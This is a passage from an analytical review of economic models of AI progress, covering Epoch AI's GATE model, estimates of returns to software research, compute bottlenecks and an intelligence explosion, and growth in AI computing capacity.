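Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked how quickly AI would go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) assumes that AI becomes steadily more capable as training compute grows. The key input is how much more effective compute AI needs to do 100% of tasks than to do 20%. In the model, AI also takes over parts of the research on chips and algorithms, which closes this gap sooner. Davidson expected the step to take about three years,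 according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model, as it explains in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, and released its own successor, GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), in March 2025. GATE keeps the compute gap but adds a model of the economy that determines how much is invested in AI.

### How GATE works

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) has three modules, for AI development, automation and the wider economy. They form a loop in which investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output goes back into investment.

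The first module tracks the compute stock, Q, in FLOP per year:

yearly change in Q = I × H − 0.3 × Q.

I is spending on new compute at normal prices, and H is the number of FLOP per year that a dollar buys. About 30% of the compute stock fails or becomes obsolete each year. Fast expansion costs extra because chip factories take years to build. With the default inputs, adding as much compute in a year as already exists costs ten times the normal price.

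Research makes chips better and algorithms more efficient. For chips, the equation is

growth rate of H = θ × R^λ / H^φ,

where R is research spending and θ sets how productive it is. The exponent φ makes progress harder as chips improve. Algorithmic efficiency, S, follows an equation of the same form. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling research spending raises the growth rate by only 10%. Both kinds of progress also slow down as they approach a fixed ceiling.

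The effective compute available each year is Q × S. Part of it goes into training, where it adds to the largest training run, and the rest runs AI workers. The second module converts the size of the largest run into f, the share of tasks that machines can do. With the default inputs,

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ M − 30.6) / 5.9,

where M is the effective compute of the largest run, multiplied by up to 316 because extra inference can partly make up for less training. Machines start with 10% of tasks, gain nothing until M reaches 10^30.6, and can do everything at 10^36.5. In between, each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points.

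The number of AI workers on a task is the inference compute spent on it divided by the compute one worker needs. One worker needs from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest tasks to 10²⁴ for the hardest, which is about 30 times the estimated computation of a brain. At 40% of its peak speed, the Colossus 2 data centre could do the work of 600 million people on a task halfway up this logarithmic scale, but of only 19,000 people on the hardest tasks, and only if a model with enough training existed.

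Output then depends on a combined measure of all tasks, W, and on ordinary capital, K:

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

W = [average over all tasks of (human workers + AI workers)^r]^(1/r).

The default r is −0.65, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so tasks that only people can do limit how much automating other tasks raises output. A hypothetical planner chooses investment, research spending and the split between training and inference to give people the best consumption over time.

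| Input | Default | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective FLOP to automate everything | 10^36.5 | 10³³–10⁴¹ | Cotra's biological anchors |
| Largest training run, start of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵–2 × 10²⁶ | Google's Gemini Ultra |
| Compute gap, as a share of the distance to full automation | 0.55 | 0.4–0.8 | Judgement from weak evidence |
| Tasks already automated | 10% | 5–20% | Past spending on computing; a study of US automation |
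| Substitution parameter r | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Studies of capital and labour |
| Ceiling on further efficiency gains | 10⁴ | 50–10⁸ | Several rough arguments |
| Spending on compute, 2025 | $200 billion | $50–800 billion | Spending by large AI companies |

### Growth of 23% in 2027

With the default inputs to Epoch AI's GATE model, world output would grow 23% in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on the model, call this extremely unlikely and regard the model's qualitative results as more useful. Growth can exceed 20% a year when machines can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, when they can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) puts growth over the whole period of automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year.

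When machines can do 30% of tasks, growth is so fast because that share is rising quickly, not because it is already large. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the share rises by about 18 percentage points each year. Going from 30% to 48% doubles the maximum combined output of all tasks, provided there are enough chips to do the new work. If capital stays the same, the limit on total output rises by about 60%.

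The investment results are even further from reality. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, more than 80 times the roughly $305 billion that GATE's own inputs give for spending on compute and research. It invests this much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and the planner knows that AI will eventually be able to do all their work.

Three optional additions make the model's projections more conservative. The first lowers the returns investors expect from research, because companies can't capture all the benefits. The second has investors assume a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. The third prevents workers from moving to new tasks when machines take over their old ones. The first two together lower initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three, growth is 12% a year when machines can do 40% of tasks, and it still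 becomes explosive near full automation.

Potlogea and Ho treat the investment gap as some evidence that the world is spending too little on AI, but they acknowledge that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. The second explanation seems more likely, because real investors don't know what full automation requires or whether it is possible, and they would have to share the gains with competitors, customers and governments. Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that GATE's outputs are conditional forecasts, not Epoch AI's own predictions, and that the numerical solution can fail for some inputs.

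### Assumed and measured rates

GATE's initial rates of technological progress are lower than most measured rates. Algorithmic efficiency initially doubles every year, compared with recent estimates of threefold to twentyfold growth. Chip performance per dollar grows 1.32-fold a year, compared with 1.49-fold for AI chips since 2023. The default starting value for the largest training run is also out of date, because Grok 4 used ten times that much compute only six months into the simulated period.

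The table shows how long automation would take under GATE's default map from compute to tasks at different constant growth rates, if developers used as much extra inference as GATE allows. The 50-fold rate combines fivefold growth in training compute with Ho's best guess of tenfold growth in efficiency. The 15-fold rate uses threefold growth in efficiency instead. The two lower rates allow for slower growth in compute, which also slows algorithmic progress.

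| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years from 2025 until machines can do new tasks | Years from 2025 until they can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 15-fold | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| 5-fold | 3.4 | 12 |
| 3-fold | 5.0 | 17 |

Starting from Grok 4 instead would bring full automation forward by only a few months if growth is 15-fold a year. The date depends more on the training requirement, which ranges over eight orders of magnitude. Crossing that range takes nearly seven years at 15-fold annual growth and 17 years at threefold.

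The faster rates probably can't last that long under GATE's other assumptions. Efficiency growing tenfold a year would reach the default ceiling of 10⁴ in four years. Full automation would then still take a training run of 10³⁰ physical FLOP, 2,000 times Grok 4's total and more than four times the largest run Nesov expects in 2031. The paper's text gives a ceiling of 10⁵, which would reduce the requirement to 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the model economy typically has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, which seems more consistent with the physical limits than automation in the early 2030s.

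Other defaults may be too pessimistic. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. In GATE, expanding the compute stock that fast would cost about 12 times the normal price, but buyers have been getting more performance per dollar. The default for inference is also low. Running at 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 alone performs nearly twice as many operations in a year as GATE allows for all AI inference at the start of 2025.

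### When machines can build machines

Once machines can do all production work, including building more machines, the economy no longer depends on the number of workers. Trammell and Korinek write the simplest case as

Y = AK + BL,

where A is roughly the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 1, the economy reinvests half its output and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, their number grows 40% a year. If better technology raises A to 2, it grows 90% a year. Steady technical progress therefore makes growth accelerate, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

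GATE leaves out part of this effect because it holds general technology (A in its production function) constant. Growth in models of this kind therefore tends to level off after full automation. The GATE paper acknowledges that this may make its growth estimates too low.

Wages stagnate if machines are perfect substitutes for workers and only machines improve, but rise quickly if machines are even slightly imperfect substitutes. Workers do worse if land or other natural resources are scarce. If natural resources earn a fixed 5% of income, a fully automated economy with technical progress of 1% a year can still grow 20% a year, but wages fall instead of stagnating when machines are perfect substitutes and only machines improve.

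If machines can build machines but consumer goods still need people, growth can be fast without making workers irrelevant. In one special case, consumption grows at a fixed fraction of the growth rate of capital, and labour's share of income stays constant. If that fraction is one third and capital grows 40% a year, consumption grows about 13% a year. Trammell and Korinek regard this case as possible but fragile, because it requires the elasticity of substitution between people and machines in making consumer goods to be exactly 1.

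When some tasks stay human, they put a limit on output that no amount of computing can remove. With GATE's default r and unlimited machine work on every automated task, the combined task measure, W, can rise by at most these factors:

| Share of tasks machines do | If displaced workers move to other tasks | If they can't move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 |
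| 90% | 345 | 35 |

Output eventually rises by the same factor, once investment in ordinary capital has caught up. A limit of 345 times present output seems unlikely to constrain growth much, but a limit of 2.5 times allows only about 30 years of normal growth at 3% a year. The last tasks to be automated therefore matter far more than the first ones.

In Trammell and Korinek's version of the task model, partial automation acts like an increase in workers' productivity, because workers move into the remaining tasks while machines do the rest. With GATE's value of r, if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, automation adds about 2.5% a year to workers' productivity, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Growth accelerates when that share shrinks by a larger percentage every year, as it does on GATE's straight line.

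Full automation doesn't require fast progress in AI, according to the same review. If people can build machines that do all work, however expensive those machines are, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, and faster progress will make this happen sooner.

### Will growth be explosive?

Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments for explosive growth. The first is that an economy that can produce its own workers gets increasing returns, because more output pays for more workers and more research, which raise output further. Growth then accelerates if doubling both workers and capital raises output by a factor of at least about 1.6 (2^0.68), before counting any improvement in technology. Economists usually assume a factor of 2. The second is that the number of AI workers could grow very quickly even without better technology. The third is that automating most tasks would cause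 a huge one-off jump in output. If machines did 90% of tasks and r were −1, output would rise 100-fold, or 58% a year if spread over ten years.

They also assess nine objections. They think five are each unlikely to prevent explosive growth: regulation, inputs such as land and energy that are hard to expand, slow automation, AI too unreliable to use unsupervised, and statistics that miss the growth. They think the other four are each very unlikely to prevent it: research becoming too hard, a preference for human-made goods, the precedent of earlier technologies, and physical limits. The objections tend to hold or fail together. For example, low substitutability between tasks would strengthen several at once. The ratings therefore can't simply be added up to get an overall probability.

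The most direct objection to GATE is that automation could be slow. If some tasks need vastly more compute or data than others, the gains could be spread over so many decades that growth never becomes explosive. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years is only 12% growth a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the largest plausible gap in training compute, about ten orders of magnitude, would take at most 30 to 40 years to cross.

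Growth spread evenly over forty years would actually stay below 30% a year, since the same rise would then take only 26%. The stronger reply is that the last tasks to be automated contribute the most to output, so growth would be slow at first and then extremely fast. That holds only if machines can eventually do nearly everything.

### From compute to tasks

The weakest part of GATE is the function that converts effective compute into the share of tasks automated. Nobody has measured this relationship. The scaling laws the paper cites predict a model's loss, but they don't directly predict whether the model can run a warehouse or close a sale.

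GATE defends the approach mainly with the history of AI. General methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten those that rely on human expertise, and larger training runs have predictably produced better models. The paper concludes that few factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. It also uses the straight line for simplicity, and the model would work with any other curve.

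This is good evidence that more effective compute makes AI more capable, but it is little evidence of how many tasks each tenfold increase adds. The GATE paper describes the evidence for the compute gap as weak. Its default value for the gap comes partly from studies suggesting that AI could automate a lot of work within a decade, combined with the assumption that compute would grow by five orders of magnitude in that time.

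Effective compute is also hard to measure independently of what AI can do, because researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from models' losses or benchmark scores. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but this doesn't contradict GATE, because a large enough gain in efficiency can always account for it. To test the line properly, researchers would need to estimate effective compute in advance and then check which jobs AI took over.

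GATE's predictions can be roughly checked for late 2026. On its default line, new automation starts when the largest training run reaches about 10²⁸ effective FLOP, assuming maximum use of extra inference. Outside estimates put the largest runs of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ physical FLOP. A year and a half of threefold yearly algorithmic progress raises that to 7 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP, just below the threshold, while tenfold yearly progress raises it to 4 × 10²⁸, well above it. AI should therefore have had little effect on the economy so far. That fits the small productivity gains in the Federal Reserve staff paper, but many other curves would fit them too.

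Robots are a clearer problem for GATE's single scale of task difficulty, on which more compute always unlocks the next task. The robot world models in *RoboJEPA* learned simple movements with less compute than GPT-3's training took, yet cleaning a kitchen remained unreliable in early 2026, partly because robots lacked data. Language models later succeeded at controlling robots, which shows that frontier training can help automate physical work, but not that compute alone determines the order in which machines learn tasks. The GATE paper lists missing data and the lack of a distinction between manual and mental work among its limitations.

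The optional uncertainty in GATE doesn't address this. Investors in the model may believe that automation will stall at 30%, but it always reaches 100%. The simulations therefore show how doubt reduces investment, but not what happens if automation does stall. With GATE's default r, an economy stuck at 30% automation would run into the 2.5-fold limit on W.

In outside reviews published by Epoch AI, Golub, an economist, praised GATE as a rich framework for linking AI to investment and expected it to have a real impact. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found its parameters very different from what he considers likely. Epoch AI says further work would include calibrating the model with real-world data.

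### Why track frontier training at all?

Economists can use frontier training to anticipate changes that past data don't show, because training happens before new abilities reach the economy. Hardware prices and productivity statistics describe machines already in use. A training run can produce an AI model that does new kinds of work, and its developer can deploy it on existing chips within weeks. A growth model like GATE can represent this, whereas Nordhaus's elasticity stays constant unless the modeler changes it.

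Separating training from the compute stock also avoids mistaking a company's spending on training for technical progress in every machine. In GATE, the money for a larger run has to come out of consumption or other investment, and the run only changes which tasks machines can do. The number of AI workers still depends on the chips available for inference. A modeller should let the economy determine how fast training grows, as GATE does, because fivefold growth can't last.

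The data are sparse, however, because only a few companies train frontier models and they disclose little. If a company doubled the compute for its largest training run without disclosing it, the increase might affect the company's products but would not appear in the data.

The largest training run is also a poor measure of productive capacity, because two economies with the same best model could differ a hundredfold in how many copies they can run. And the largest run doesn't always produce the best model, as happened in the years after GPT-4.

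## What happens in a growth model driven by better algorithms?

Better algorithms could make AI progress accelerate on a fixed number of chips if AI systems can do the research. Each gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would look for the next gain. But each gain is harder to find than the last. If the extra researchers more than make up for this, progress keeps speeding up, which is known as a software intelligence explosion.

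### How research effort becomes efficiency

Economists give research a production function of its own. In semi-endogenous growth theory, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, progress comes from research but continues at a steady pace only if research effort keeps growing. For algorithms, the function is

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ / S^β,

where S is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β determines how much harder improvement becomes as S rises. GATE uses an equation of this form for both chips and algorithms.

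If R stays constant, progress slows as S rises. For S to grow at a steady rate, R^λ must grow as fast as S^β. In logarithmic rates, λ times the growth of R must equal β times the growth of S, so

r = λ / β = growth rate of S / growth rate of R.

This ratio is called the returns to software research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays the same. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S, and the equation becomes

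growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β).

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and growth speeds up as S rises. If r is below 1, growth slows down. If r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate.

### One case on each side of the threshold

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, and fades if it takes three times as many.

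| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (r = 0.63) | Months | Papers needed (r = 1.71) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates if the number of papers needed for each doubling of efficiency grows more slowly than the number of AI researchers, which doubles each time. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, so efficiency would become infinite. In reality, physical limits would slow progress at some point, though nobody knows how far away they are.

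Progress can be fast for a while even when r is below 1. Suppose efficiency takes one month to double when AI takes over the research. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first ten months. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the fourth takes about a week. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

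### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson give a rough example for algorithms of all kinds. Median efficiency on large problems rose 28% a year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4.

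Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, does the same for language models. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a logarithmic rate of 0.86. He estimates that efficiency grows at a rate of 0.92, or 2.5-fold a year, so r is 1.07. He mainly measures the fall in compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, because that determines how many AI researchers a chip can support. Most other estimates, including those by Ho and Whitfill (2025) for language models and computer vision, use training efficiency. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess programs, where efficiency means how little computation a program needs during play to reach a given strength.

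| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Judgement from several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

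Most of the ranges include 1, so the data can't settle whether progress would accelerate or fade.

### Faster progress, but from what?

Eth and Davidson think the usual estimate of threefold yearly growth in efficiency is too low because it leaves out post-training. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho agrees and guesses tenfold instead. He expects this to raise estimates of r several-fold, but by the simple ratio it about doubles them, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

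Ho also argues that some gains credited to researchers in the estimates came from using scale-dependent innovations in larger training runs. Those gains would stop if hardware were fixed.

The table shows both corrections, using Tadepalli's figure for staff growth. The last column assumes that half of efficiency growth, on a logarithmic scale, depended on growing compute.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if research gets all the credit | r if research gets half the credit |
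|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The figure of one half comes from experiments on pre-training and may be too pessimistic for the tenfold rate, which also includes post-training and better data. Ho considers it possible that AI researchers could start an explosion just by building better tasks for reinforcement learning. Overall, though, reviewing the evidence made him think an explosion is less likely. He gives about a 15% chance that automated research would raise efficiency 100,000-fold in a year.

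### Can AI researchers do without more experiments?

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If hardware stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold, they may spend most of their time waiting for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and the compute used for experiments. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, and the threshold is still r = 1. If σ is below 1, the number of experiments eventually limits research, however many researchers there are.

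In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, σ is 0.83, and even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The limit is very sensitive to σ. If labour and compute have equal weight, the standard formula gives a 32-fold limit when σ is 0.83 but only a threefold limit when it is 0.61, GATE's default for tasks in the wider economy.

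Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ at 2.58 for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They based this on how much the companies increased compute per researcher as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. A large increase means the two are good substitutes.

Their second version counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models instead of raw compute. Each of these experiments needed more compute as models grew, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

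Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Denain and Wu later found that final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending, which also casts doubt on the ratio.

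Whether an explosion is possible may depend less on σ than on how large experiments have to be. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many of these experiments. Labour and experiments then grow together, so neither limits the other. But if only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, better algorithms don't let the chips run more of them, because each experiment still uses the same share of the chips.

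There is evidence for both views. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and says that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find other ways around the bottleneck. They could remove bugs before running an experiment, stop it once the result is clear, and focus on prompting and fine-tuning, which need little compute. Even so, Eth and Davidson lower their range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when hardware is fixed. They also note that new models take months to train, but they expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers could shorten the runs by using part of each efficiency gain to save time.

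Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that historical data can't resolve these questions. An automated summary of their post includes a calculation that weights compute at two thirds of research input and labour at one third. Efficiency grows threefold a year, research compute 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. These figures imply an r of 0.96 when both inputs grow. If only labour grows, r falls to a third of that, or 0.32. Even if efficiency grew tenfold a year, r in this labour-only case would be 0.67, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute needed for experiments.

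Ho and Whitfill propose that AI companies randomly assign different compute budgets to researchers and compare how much progress they make. They also suggest measuring how much of the efficiency gains come from data, and testing innovations at different scales. The first experiment would be the most useful for growth models, because it would directly measure how well researchers can replace compute. Companies would have to run some of their research with less compute than they could provide.

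### When AI can do only part of the research

The threshold of r = 1 assumes that AI can do every research task. Tadepalli's model drops this assumption and requires two things. Efficiency must improve fast enough to keep adding AI researchers, and the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough to keep those tasks from limiting progress. More efficient AI doesn't help with tasks it can't do, and if AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same compute is divided among more tasks.

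Tadepalli estimates the second condition using METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. He attributes 46% of the growth in the horizon to better software and gets returns of 3.45, above the threshold of 1.

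Efficiency is therefore the more likely bottleneck. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. His model leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, so it may produce explosions too often.

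The calculation depends on how well METR's tasks represent AI research. The tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, whereas a researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking. If AI systems improve at making that decision more slowly than their time horizon grows, the human share of the work will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

### Dividing the work among a million researchers

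Standard models allow for researchers duplicating some of each other's work, but still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, build and test one round of improvements before starting the next.

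Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. The limit rises as tools for dividing and coordinating work improve, and he gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as one such tool.

Limiting how many researchers can work usefully at once changes the result in Eth and Davidson's accelerating case. Each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, and the number of AI researchers doubles each time. If all of them can work usefully, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If the useful number grows only 1.75-fold with each doubling, efficiency becomes infinite after 14 months. If it grows 1.5-fold, every doubling takes two months and progress never accelerates. The ordinary estimate of r is 1.71 in all three cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

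Trammell gives two reasons why AI research is hard to split into parallel work. Many steps in an experiment depend on earlier steps, so more chips can run more experiments at once but can't make each one arbitrarily short. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. AI systems should be able to coordinate more easily than people, because a new copy can start with all the information the others have. Trammell expects this advantage to bring a large one-off gain, after which the limits on parallel work could matter again.

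Trammell doesn't think such limits will necessarily delay an explosion. AI researchers could also become more intelligent individually, which would speed up research without increasing their number. Nobody has measured how quickly the limit rises. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

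### What OpenAI's agents can do

AI systems already do some of the research at leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how much the company's coding agents contribute. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

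A doubling in seven months is rapid, but it doesn't mean that research has become twice as fast. Suppose all research consisted of equally long tasks like these, agents took no time, and people did everything the agents couldn't. Research would then have been 1.3 times as fast with agents as without them in March, and 1.85 times as fast in October. The real gain could be smaller if people spend time checking the agents' work, or larger if agents also help with tasks they can't finish.

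Success also varied a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. An explosion would depend partly on this second kind of work, because better code for running models lets each chip run more AI researchers. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, but that OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development.

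The success rates also aren't enough to estimate r. They suggest that research effort has increased, but r depends on how much efficiency improves in response. As agents do more of the work, r will become harder to estimate, because the number of staff will no longer measure research effort.

Other evidence shows that activity has increased, but not how much algorithmic progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a study of the code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In that study, the share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

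METR measured progress more directly in the NanoGPT speedrun in 2026. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. AI agents did better than people on small budgets, but people became more cost-effective once budgets reached $3,000, if not sooner. The best models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The agents also worked alone, so the result is weak evidence of how much they help human researchers.

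### Faster AI progress and faster economic growth

A software intelligence explosion would not automatically cause explosive economic growth. Algorithms that are ten times as efficient let existing chips do ten times as much of the work AI can already do, but they don't add houses or power stations. If thinking work is a poor substitute for manual work, even a thousandfold increase in thinking work can leave output less than twice as high as before.

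Research outside AI also needs laboratories, materials and people to run experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives thinking a weight of 0.7 in research effort and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, based on the share of US research spending that goes to labour. With these weights, a thousandfold increase in thinking raises research effort 126-fold if physical inputs stay the same. The effect would be smaller if thinking were a poorer substitute for physical inputs than this formula assumes.

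The same theory suggests that ideas are harder to find in the wider economy than in software. Research effort has grown faster than income per person for decades, which corresponds to an r below 1. If AI did all the world's research and nothing else changed, growth would jump and then slow again. For growth to keep accelerating, the economy would also need to build more machines, as in the models where machines make other machines.

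### Should growth models include algorithms?

Algorithmic efficiency is the only one of the three trends that could accelerate without new hardware, and a growth model without algorithms leaves out that possibility. Eth and Davidson report higher returns to research for hardware than for software, with a value of about 5 for GPUs between 2006 and 2022. But new chips have to be manufactured before anyone can use them, whereas a better algorithm can run on existing chips immediately. Algorithmic gains also count as technical progress in the economist's sense, because they get more out of the same chips.

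The main problem is measuring r, because a small change in it, well within the error of any estimate, determines whether the model predicts an explosion or a slowdown. Assuming that efficiency will keep growing threefold or tenfold a year avoids this problem, but it hides both the feedback from AI research and the dependence on hardware.

A better model would make efficiency depend on both research effort and compute, and would be run with values of r above and below 1. The results will differ enormously, which reflects how little anyone knows about r. The share of tasks AI can do should be a separate part of the model, since efficiency gains add little to output when the remaining work still needs people.

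## How much of the growth in AI computing reaches economic output?

The combined speed of the world's AI chips has more than tripled every year since 2022, yet US output grew at an annual rate of only 1.5% in mid-2026. Much of the gap exists because AI computing is still a small part of the economy, so even rapid growth in it adds little to the total. The rest depends on what the chips are used for, how statisticians value that computing and how quickly businesses find uses for it.

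### What the chips do

The total stock of AI computing has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. By January 2026 it was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

Growth in the stock of AI computing capacity will probably slow. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A stock can't keep growing faster than the additions to it, so if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will fall towards that rate. If the stock grows between 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold a year from its January level, it will reach 35 to 45 million H100 equivalents by December 2026.

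Only a small part of this computing goes into the training runs that set records. Denain and Wu compared the cost of companies' final training runs, which produce the released models, with the companies' total spending on research computing. For the two Chinese companies in the table, they took total spending from stock market filings and estimated the cost of the runs from published details of the models.

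| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The figures give only weak support to the idea that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax's share is higher, but it would fall to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, has a share close to OpenAI's. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of operations performed is probably higher because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

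Nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly how much computing goes to research and how much to inference. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, assume an even split. If that is right and a tenth of research spending goes to final training runs, those runs account for about 5% of all spending on AI computing.

Counting FLOP can also understate how much work chips can do for customers. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so faster memory and faster links between chips can matter more than faster arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, based on an index that includes both, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. One year is too short to establish a trend, but counting only FLOP would have missed more than a third of the growth in agent capacity on a logarithmic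 scale.

The leading developers are expanding faster than the total stock of AI computing. Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this growth comes from these companies using a larger share of the world's chips, so treating it as a measure of the whole economy would overstate the growth of machine work.

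### From computing to growth

In growth accounting, which assumes that each input earns what it adds to output, an input's contribution to economic growth is

share of national income × growth rate of the input.

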